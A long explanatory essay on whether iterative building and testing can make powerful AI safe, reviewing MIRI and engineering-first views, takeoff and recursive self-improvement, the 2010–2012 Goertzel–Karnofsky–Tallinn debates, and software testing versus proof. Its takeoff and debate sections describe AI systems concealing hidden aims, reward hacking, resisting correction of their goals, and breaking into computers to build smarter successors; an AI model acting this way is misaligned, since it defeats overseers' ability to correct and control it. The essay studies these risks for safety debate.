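# Iterative building and testing as a route to powerful AI: the case for it and the risk of accidental takeoff

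## The disagreement and the terms it needs

Engineers make most technologies safe by building them, watching how they fail and correcting the next version. Researchers disagree about whether this method will also work for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability. Some think it is the only way to build AI that is both powerful and safe. Others think that applying it to increasingly capable systems could set off an unintended and irreversible rise in AI ability.

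In practice, the disagreement is about what a team should do when it has a working AI system and a way to make it stronger, such as a larger training run or a better training method, but doesn't know exactly how the stronger system will behave. The team can build it and find out, or wait until they can explain why it will be safe.

### The two positions

The engineering-first position is that people learn to make AI safe mainly by building systems, testing them and correcting them. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that errors accumulate in any long chain of reasoning unless observation removes them. An argument of twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly,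 so it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and so it practises iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI models to users and learning about their faults from real use. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on a 2025 book about extinction from AI. In the discussion under it, he argues that a model with dangerous hidden aims would have to conceal them perfectly, generation after generation, while still failing at other tasks. He thinks it far more likely that people would see a series of increasingly large failures.

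The theory-first position is that people must understand why a powerful system will be safe before they build it. Its best-known defenders work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out that developers make modern AI by running a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, not by designing its parts. They cannot then explain why the network makes a given choice, so a system might pass an ethics test without having the values the test was meant to detect. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, co-author of the book that Barak discusses, adds in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment has to work on the first critical try, which is the first time a system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its aims are wrong.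 MIRI's model of success is the space probe, which engineers cannot test in the place where it will fly. They sometimes get it right anyway because they have strong predictive theories, but MIRI sees no such theories in AI.

Almost nobody holds either position in its pure form. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from systems too weak to kill them. He does not ask for proof of safety, and would settle for a powerful system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Ben Goertzel, an AI builder and early critic of the theory-first camp, wrote in a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that he wanted experiment and theory to grow together. The remaining dispute is about how far evidence from weak systems applies to stronger ones, and what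 people should do when it no longer does.

### When iterative design works

Iterative design is the cycle of building a version, observing its faults, fixing them and building the next. It makes a technology safe if people can see the faults, if they can survive and reverse them, and if the next version is similar enough for the lessons to still apply.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shows in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) how easily people lose sight of faults. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the programs fail silently and the customers are no better off. Wentworth sees the same structure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. The method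 corrects mistakes that raters notice, but it also favours mistakes they overlook. This is a form of reward hacking, scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

Faults can also stay hidden when nobody has a reason to conceal them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large trial lasting decades would have revealed what the lead did to people. Wentworth also imagines an AI-designed fusion generator, small enough for a garage, that works as promised but that anyone could turn into a bomb. Years of ordinary use would not expose the problem, because people running the generator for electricity would have no reason to look for it.

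Surviving a failure does not guarantee that it can be reversed. MIRI argues that a capable system with a settled aim would treat any attempt to change that aim as an obstacle. If so, developers might see a fault clearly and come to no immediate harm, but still be unable to correct it.

Most of the disagreement is over the third condition. One commenter on Barak's post observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting does not necessarily make a lesson invalid. Barak adds that developers work through a sequence of models, so what they learn from the first *n* has to hold only for model *n* + 1. They never have to leap from today's models to the most powerful ones. This argument is good as long as a small increase in ability is also a small increase in what the system could do to people. The theory-first side doubts this because some step, however small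 the measured increase in ability, must take AI from being unable to overpower its makers to being able to.

People who agree on the hazards still disagree about whether they make failure certain. Max Harms, replying to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), imagines an extremely careful project that starts with a roughly human-level system that mostly accepts correction. Harms puts the chance of ruin at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about the goal. The chance of escaping all three is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. These are guesses, which Harms presents as thinking aloud. The calculation also assumes the hazards are independent; if they tend to occur together, the chance of escape is somewhat higher. Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless, but disagrees with Wentworth that anyone can know in advance that it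 must fail.

Wentworth concludes that if iterative design works for AI, humanity probably survives, so effort should go to the situations in which it fails. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* objects that developers can help decide which situation they end up in, for instance by taking smaller steps or waiting longer between them. Both remedies need time, and how much time people will have is the subject of a separate argument about takeoff.

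### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares several ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines speed by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known. A smooth takeoff, in which ability rises without sudden jumps, could also be too fast for anyone to keep up with.

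A hard takeoff is one too fast for people to respond to. The reference page *AI takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, gives a range from minutes to months, which overlaps with the range Bostrom calls moderate. No single figure can settle the boundary, because it depends on how quickly people can notice a fault, agree on what it means and fix it. A slow takeoff leaves time to refine safety measures by iteration, as a course text from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out.

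The usual explanation for a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain in ability speeds up the next. Chen and colleagues' survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), uses the term broadly, covering both systems that refine themselves within fixed bounds and loops that conduct research on their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

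Feedback of this kind can level off. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total gain approaches a limit of twice the first improvement. If each makes possible another at least as large, the total has no limit, and the speed of the takeoff depends on how long each round takes.

### Three routes to an accidental takeoff

An accidental takeoff is one that begins during ordinary development or testing, without the developers intending or expecting it. It could begin in three ways, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

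The system might improve itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that breaks into computers over the internet and uses them to build something smarter than itself. Harms describes a quieter possibility, in which thousands of copies of one model work together on a shared scratchpad, one copy finds a better way of thinking, and the rest pick it up. The whole group becomes more capable without a new training run that the developers could approve or refuse.

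A larger training run might yield far more ability than anyone expected, even if the system plays no part in its own improvement. MIRI says that AI companies can predict little about what their next generation of systems will be able to do. The book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares imagines such a case with a fictional model called Sable. Its makers use a new training method, and in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody knows beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as a real precedent for rapid gains in ability. In three days, the program went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any human. The precedent is limited because Go has fixed rules and an exact score, and the developers had set out to build a very strong player.

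Developers might also hand over research work step by step until people no longer set the pace. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits early in 2025, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic says most progress in AI comes from a routine: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." That routine is iterative design, and Anthropic says Claude excels at it. The work that developers are handing over therefore includes the engineering-first method. Once AI writes code faster than people can review it, developers must either wait for review or review less of the code.

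This last route is only loosely "accidental", because the companies have discussed it in public. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has since written of "early signs" of it in existing systems, and that Anthropic thinks AI will most likely continue to speed up the research while people keep control of it. Any surprise would be about when people lost that control.

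### Surprise and catastrophe

A capability can arrive unexpectedly without being catastrophic, though people often treat the two claims as one. For example, a training run might produce a model that is unexpectedly good at mathematics and does exactly what its users ask. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book identifies three open questions underlying the book's thesis: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. An unexpected jump in ability would not answer the first two.

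Catastrophe does not require surprise either, because developers could forecast every gain in ability correctly and still fail at alignment. Barak expects steady progress, yet he grants that once AI models run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause damage as severe as extinction if they all suddenly acted with malice. He is optimistic because he believes people would notice the warning signs and correct the problems first.

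### Four questions for each case

In software engineering, nuclear physics, aviation and AI, people have built things and learned from how those things behaved. We can compare these cases by asking four questions about each.

1. Was the failure visible? What counts is whether the people in charge noticed the fault, or could have noticed it with the tests they had, before it did its main harm.
2. Was it survivable? This covers the people whom the failure touched, and also whether anyone remained able to undo the damage and try again.
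3. Could theory have predicted it? Almost any failure looks predictable afterwards, so the fair standard is what people knew, or could have worked out, at the time. Theory also bears on whether a lesson from one version will hold for the next.
4. Did the process feed on itself? A fault that stays the same size can wait for a repair. One that grows with each round leaves people less time the longer they take to notice it.

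## The 2010–2012 exchange between AI builders and the Singularity Institute

Between 2010 and 2012, several people wrote down predictions about AI in a public argument with the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Large language models did not exist yet, so both sides had to reason about what powerful AI would be like and how people would build it. Much of what they said was specific enough to check. Without predictions written beforehand, it is hard to say afterwards whether theory could have predicted something.

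### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was building OpenCog, a system he hoped would become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. His 2010 essay attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's Scary Idea, the claim that an AGI will almost certainly kill everyone unless its makers base it on a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly. He was partly responding to supporters of the Institute who, as he recalls in Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), had been leaving comments on his blog saying, in effect, that the Institute had proved OpenCog would be lethal if it worked.

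Goertzel could not find a written argument for the idea, so he reconstructed one with four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with no respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
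4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from an AGI whose makers have proved it friendly.

He agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the first plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed a great deal over history and are still recognisable. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He thought nobody could yet estimate the odds in the fourth premise, because they would depend on features of the system that people would discover by experimenting with early AGIs.

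Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof covers a mathematical description of a machine, but the real machine runs in a physical world that people don't fully understand. Karnofsky (2012), a critique discussed below, quotes a related worry from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and then found that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure", and they still make these mistakes after decades of practice.

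Goertzel's alternative had four steps. Developers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and household robots. They would study how these systems behave, including their ethics. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would then use the theory to decide what to do next, which might be to build a superhuman system, to pause, or to build an "AI Nanny" that guards people against dangerous technology. The plan starts with engineering but still requires a theory before the dangerous decision. It also assumes that the early systems are safe to experiment on.

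### The Institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser became the Institute's executive director after Goertzel's essay appeared, and the two men debated by email in early 2012. Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer who worked with the Institute, told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, she gave the argument about random minds when he asked why, and when he objected, she claimed only that the risk was above zero. He said he had had much the same conversation with several others at the Institute.

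He asked the Institute to disown the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the view was common at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the idea and write such an argument for whatever he still believed. This was a large concession about the Institute's writing, but it left open whether the idea was true.

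The obvious objection to Goertzel's programme is that one of its early experimental systems might take off. In the dialogue, Muehlhauser accepted a premise that supports this objection, although he did not raise the objection himself. The premise came from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, who had argued that advanced AI systems will try to improve themselves because a more capable system is better at reaching almost any goal. If so, a system that people build only to study may try to make itself more capable. Goertzel thought Omohundro's argument worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, which he did not expect. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was sympathetic to the Institute, had argued in 2011 that every form of hard takeoff is dangerous because people can neither correct its course nor reverse it.

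Yudkowsky explained his own distrust of testing a year later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). If a thousand draws from a barrel whose contents never change turned up no faults, he would accept that the next draw has less than a one in a thousand chance of being faulty. (A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 1 in 1,002.) But he argued that ten thousand successful trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. A system that becomes superintelligent will meet new conditions, and each time it modifies itself it could introduce a critical fault.

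His example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles, which at first it can do only by making people happy. Its programmers see ten thousand happy people. Later the AI becomes able to manufacture smiling faces directly and no longer needs the people. Its goal has been the same throughout, but the programmers never knew what it was.

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two researchers in the conversation, found this AI very strange because it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, yet its goal was extremely crude. They suspected that a design this brittle would fail at other things first, so working well and being safe would tend to go together. Yudkowsky answered that experience would correct an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken values. An AI that believed objects fall upwards would soon see evidence that it was wrong, but if a tenth of its values were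 wrong, nothing it observed would reveal the error.

This is a good reason to doubt that passing a test proves a system safe, but it does not show that running the test is dangerous. The test is dangerous only if the system can start a takeoff while its developers still believe it is an early prototype. Goertzel thought human-level intelligence would be obvious when it arrived, and his programme depends more on that belief than on anything he said about human values.

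### The AI that only gives directions

People kept asking Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, whether they should donate to the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) records their call with Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, and about six weeks of emails that followed the call.

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have nothing useful to prepare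 for a bomb squad.

Tallinn thought the burden of proof lay with those who said the work could not be useful. He cited a remark by Bostrom: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." If Bostrom is right, developers could see each new version become safer and wrongly conclude that the next one would be safer too.

Karnofsky's main proposal was an AGI that works like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets you ask for a different one but doesn't drive the car. He wrote a short program for such an AGI. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, then uses a fixed set of data to predict the result of every possible action and scores each result. It shows the user the highest-scoring action but doesn't carry it out. Only the prediction step would have to do more than existing people and computers can, and Karnofsky imagined that step as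 a copy of human prediction running on better hardware.

Tallinn replied that such a machine would be unstable, because someone could easily connect it to a "master" program. The master would repeatedly query the adviser for the best next action and carry it out, turning the adviser into an agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal. He imagined a master program that queries which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a powerful adviser would be dangerous, but he was more worried that a greedy person would use it to take over the world, which research on friendly AI would do little to prevent.

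They also disagreed about how anyone would reach AGI. Karnofsky accepted that a program could become superhuman at chess by trial and error, because programmers know the rules and can simulate as many games as they like. Reaching general intelligence this way would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world, which he thought infeasible. And a program that rewrites its own code needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement, so its programmers would first have to understand and formalise what general intelligence is. He argued that by then they could simply build the Google Maps version.

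Tallinn expected AGI to come from "a drawn out and iterative process" like any other complex software project, not from someone writing down an algorithm and pressing a key to run it. Because software teams are always short of good programmers, he thought an AGI team would use its unfinished AI as a programmer, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own next version. Karnofsky agreed that developers would ask an unfinished AGI to suggest improvements and would consider its suggestions, but he did not think they would let it act freely in the world.

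The prediction of iterative design came from Tallinn, who was defending the Institute. He saw it as a route to danger because each version would help build the next. But a long series of versions also gives people many chances to inspect the system, which is what Goertzel wanted.

By the end, Tallinn gave Karnofsky's scenario less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, because it required too many things to be true at once. Karnofsky thought the same about the Institute's scenario. He concluded that their differences had less to do with computer science than with how to handle uncertainty and how people would choose to use AI.

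### Karnofsky's critique and Yudkowsky's answer

Karnofsky turned these doubts into a long public critique in May 2012. The first of his three main objections was about testing. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on an AGI it had built with a friendly goal, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He reasoned that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". The Institute would be relying on a complicated, untested theory, and by its own account a small error would be fatal.

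The second objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between tools, such as Google Maps, and agents. He argued that tools are safer and that people could use a tool AGI to test a goal before giving it to an agent. The third was that the Institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI, whereas he thought specialised AI would probably change the world first. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

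Yudkowsky's reply focused on tools. He pointed out that no real program can check every possible action, and that even Google Maps has to search selectively. A planner that outperforms people must therefore be good at inventing things. For the Rubik's Cube, for example, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write code, which is much more than copying human prediction onto faster hardware.

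He also doubted that having a person read the plan would provide much protection. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, nobody can check that claim by reading the sequence. Telling the machine to prefer plans that people understand creates new problems, because it then has a reason to influence what they believe. Most software also acts without giving advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the trades.

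### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky was right that nobody would build a perfect simulation of the world, but wrong about what that implied. Developers trained language models to predict text that people had written, which gave the models a great deal of knowledge about the world without a simulator. They later added trial and error on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Developers never formalised general intelligence. They judge improvements by test scores, which is partly why reward hacking is a problem. Karnofsky had also said that superhuman chess programs owed more to human design than to learning from the rules alone. That was fair in 2011, but AlphaGo Zero later learned Go from the rules alone, which he had thought was uncommon.

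The Institute did not foresee language models either, though Muehlhauser came closer. He said in 2013 that the fastest route to AGI was probably some "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". In the same conversation, Yudkowsky expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. He thought a question-answering AI with no goals of its own might take 50 years longer to build than a friendly AI. Developers have since built chatbots that answer questions in ordinary English without first building a friendly superintelligence, though whether these chatbots have goals is debatable.

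Karnofsky was right about tools and agents for a while. The first widely used chatbots produced text for a person to read and use or ignore. Then companies connected language models to web browsers, code and other software. A simple agent is a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, and feeds back the result, which is very close to Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky had said that letting Google Maps drive your car was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

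Karnofsky had traced this part of the argument to intuitions about people, and on the whole Tallinn's intuitions were better. Karnofsky expected developers to withhold the power to act from AI until they were very confident it was safe. Many gave AI that power sooner, because agents are useful and competitors were building them. A safety plan therefore cannot assume that people will keep using AI as a tool after they learn how to make it an agent, although this does not show that a tool would have been unsafe.

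Tallinn was also clearly right about an unfinished AI working as a programmer, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. Yudkowsky deserves credit too for saying in 2013 that he expected humans and AIs to build AI together. But people still choose much of the work, so Karnofsky's picture of humans and computers working in tandem has also held up. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, by 2031, an estimate that now looks cautious.

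Amodei had suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's ideas about intelligent systems. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Tallinn had doubted that big companies other than Google would do this, but he also named AGI startups, which describes OpenAI and Anthropic quite well. Amodei was about half right that the Institute's framework would not fit. Developers do not write a goal into a language model as a formula, and the model does not become more capable by editing its own source code. But the Institute's basic worry that a capable system might pursue aims its makers did not intend applies to language models too, and Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, takes it seriously.

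For the same reason, Karnofsky was wrong to forecast that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove unimportant. It became a field of research called alignment, with teams at all the leading AI companies. He was more accurate about the Institute's mathematics, most of which has had little use in training current models. His forecast about a supposedly friendly AGI remains untested because nobody has built an AGI with a proof of safety.

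Goertzel's system did not reach the human-level intelligence he hoped for, but others carried out the first half of his programme. Companies built early, fairly general systems, and researchers now study how they behave, including their ethics. These systems' failures have mostly been visible and survivable, which fits Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress better than it fits Yudkowsky's view. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually enough for people to plot them on charts, but that he did not expect this.

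The second half of Goertzel's plan has gone badly. He wanted a solid theory next, then a collective decision about whether to continue. No such theory exists, and companies have kept building stronger systems without one. No experiment on an early AI is yet known to have set off a hard takeoff. That counts against the idea that weak prototypes are already dangerous, but it provides little evidence about systems that can do AI research, which is where both sides expected the danger to come from.

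### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. In the 2013 conversation, he still wanted to leave the hard philosophical problems until developers had better AI to experiment with. He said the right laboratory was the one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that pure theory was a poor substitute.

By early 2015 he believed the risk was real. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he had taken the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they knew of some strong counterargument. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people in the field, and found that most had not thought about the risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then got a much better reception than he had predicted, and he saw no AI researcher answer it with his own distinction between tools and agents.

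He also changed his mind because of the technology. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, suggested that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. His tool was also supposed to be transparent, which neural networks are not. In 2012 he had known that both problems were possible but thought them unlikely. He now considered the tool approach more likely to prove infeasible than he had then, though not hopeless.

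He also became less insistent on feedback. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he used to be pessimistic about any idea that couldn't be repeatedly tested and adjusted. Reading history persuaded him that some people had achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women long before most people accepted either. Karnofsky still thought feedback was powerful, and that many people worried about AI gave it too little weight. This history is weak evidence about AI because we remember the thinkers who turned out to be right, and he adjusted for that bias using only his rough impression.

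In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky's four part playbook for dealing with AI*, Karnofsky said that much of the case for planning ahead depends on the theory that things "could move a lot faster than anyone is expecting". He has since joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safety measures to what its models can do. Wiblin, who interviewed him after the move, reports that Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gives roughly even odds of things going well if people remain this reckless.

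## What testing and proof each show about software: Ariane 5 and seL4

Karnofsky trusted feedback more than theory, Yudkowsky distrusted tests, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe. Programmers have used both testing and proof for decades, so software is a good place to see what each can establish.

People on the engineering-first side sometimes argue that one learns how an algorithm behaves only by running it. This could mean any of three things:

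- No general procedure can decide what every program will do.
- Large programs surprise their authors in practice.
- Trained systems, such as language models, have no written specification to check them against.

All three are true, but they have different consequences, and only the last is special to AI.

### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do. H's answer is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

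Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. For example, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it ever prints the number 7. The same is true of any other property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack.

Both theorems are about a single procedure that works for all programs, so they still allow proofs about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "hello" and ends will clearly stop. Programmers can also write code in a style that makes proofs easier, and a checking tool can be useful even if it gives up on hard cases. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from Galois, a company that works on software verification, explains that reasoning is usually easier to automate when a tool restricts the mathematics it uses.

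The theorems give no reason to prefer testing either. If a program has run for a year without stopping, nobody can tell from that alone whether it will stop tomorrow.

The halting problem is hardly an obstacle to proving things about a language model, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and then stops. In principle someone could check every possible input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> different inputs of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. Verification would need a proof that covers many inputs at once, and a precise statement of what to prove.

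### Ariane 5's first flight

Ariane 5, the European rocket that succeeded Ariane 4, was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Two identical units, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's movements. Each ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let engineers restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

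The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had looked for operations that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

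The rocket could have survived the error itself. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, a rule meant for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

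Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the code worked at Ariane 4's speeds, but another hundred would have given no evidence about what happened above the limit. This is a problem for Barak's argument that lessons from one AI model have to hold only for the next. Ariane 5 was the next model after Ariane 4, and a fivefold change in one quantity made the lesson false.

But better testing would have caught the fault. The Board found that engineers could have tested a unit on the ground by putting it on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals from the planned flight. Nobody did, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. They had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident,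 investigators ran a simulation with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

Theory would also have caught the fault. It required only calculating the largest value the planned flight would produce and comparing it with 32,767. The failure was also survivable, since the rocket carried no crew and the debris fell on swamp and savanna. The fault did not make itself worse, and engineers corrected the software for later flights.

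The Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, and criticised the opposite view. It also told engineers to identify every implicit assumption the code made about the values it would receive. A formal proof would have required this, because nobody can prove that the number fits without stating how fast the rocket will go. But a valid proof that used Ariane 4's speeds would not have protected Ariane 5.

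### How much testing is enough?

Even when conditions don't change, testing has a limit that can be calculated. Engineers often want software that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that no practical amount of testing can establish that software is this reliable.

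Their model assumes that a program fails at random at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is then e<sup>−λt</sup>. To be 99% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 1% chance of running that long without failing. Setting e<sup>−λt</sup> = 0.01 gives *t* = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test would have to last about 4.6 billion hours.

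| Target: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 4,600 | 6 months | 28 minutes |
| 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 years | 2 days |
| 10 million hours | 46 million | 5,300 years | 6 months |
| 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 53 years |

These figures hold only if testers notice every failure and the tests resemble real use. Ariane 4's flights did not resemble Ariane 5's, so even 4.6 billion hours of them would not have shown that the software was reliable on Ariane 5.

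Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether iterative design, which means fixing each fault as it appears, could do better. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. The program improved quickly, but each remaining fault was rarer and so took longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

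Backups written by separate teams don't solve the problem. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Ariane 5 had even less protection, because its backup used the same software as the active unit.

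In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software researcher Bev Littlewood similarly argues that scientific evidence can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. Such claims are often enough. Testing works well for faults that people can tolerate occasionally, and a popular chatbot may have enough users to reveal even rare ones quickly. But testing cannot show that an intolerable failure is rare enough, because counting such failures would require letting them happen.

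This does not prove that the theory-first side has a better method. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments also cannot show whether formal verification beats other methods at these extreme levels of reliability, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that seL4's code does only what its specification allows.

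The seL4 team wrote a specification of the kernel's permitted behaviour in formal logic, then described what its C code does in the same logic. They proved that the code can do only what the specification permits, and a program called a proof assistant checked every step. So if the proof's assumptions hold, no input, including the many that testers could never get to, can make the kernel crash or write outside the memory it should use.

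*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years to verify.

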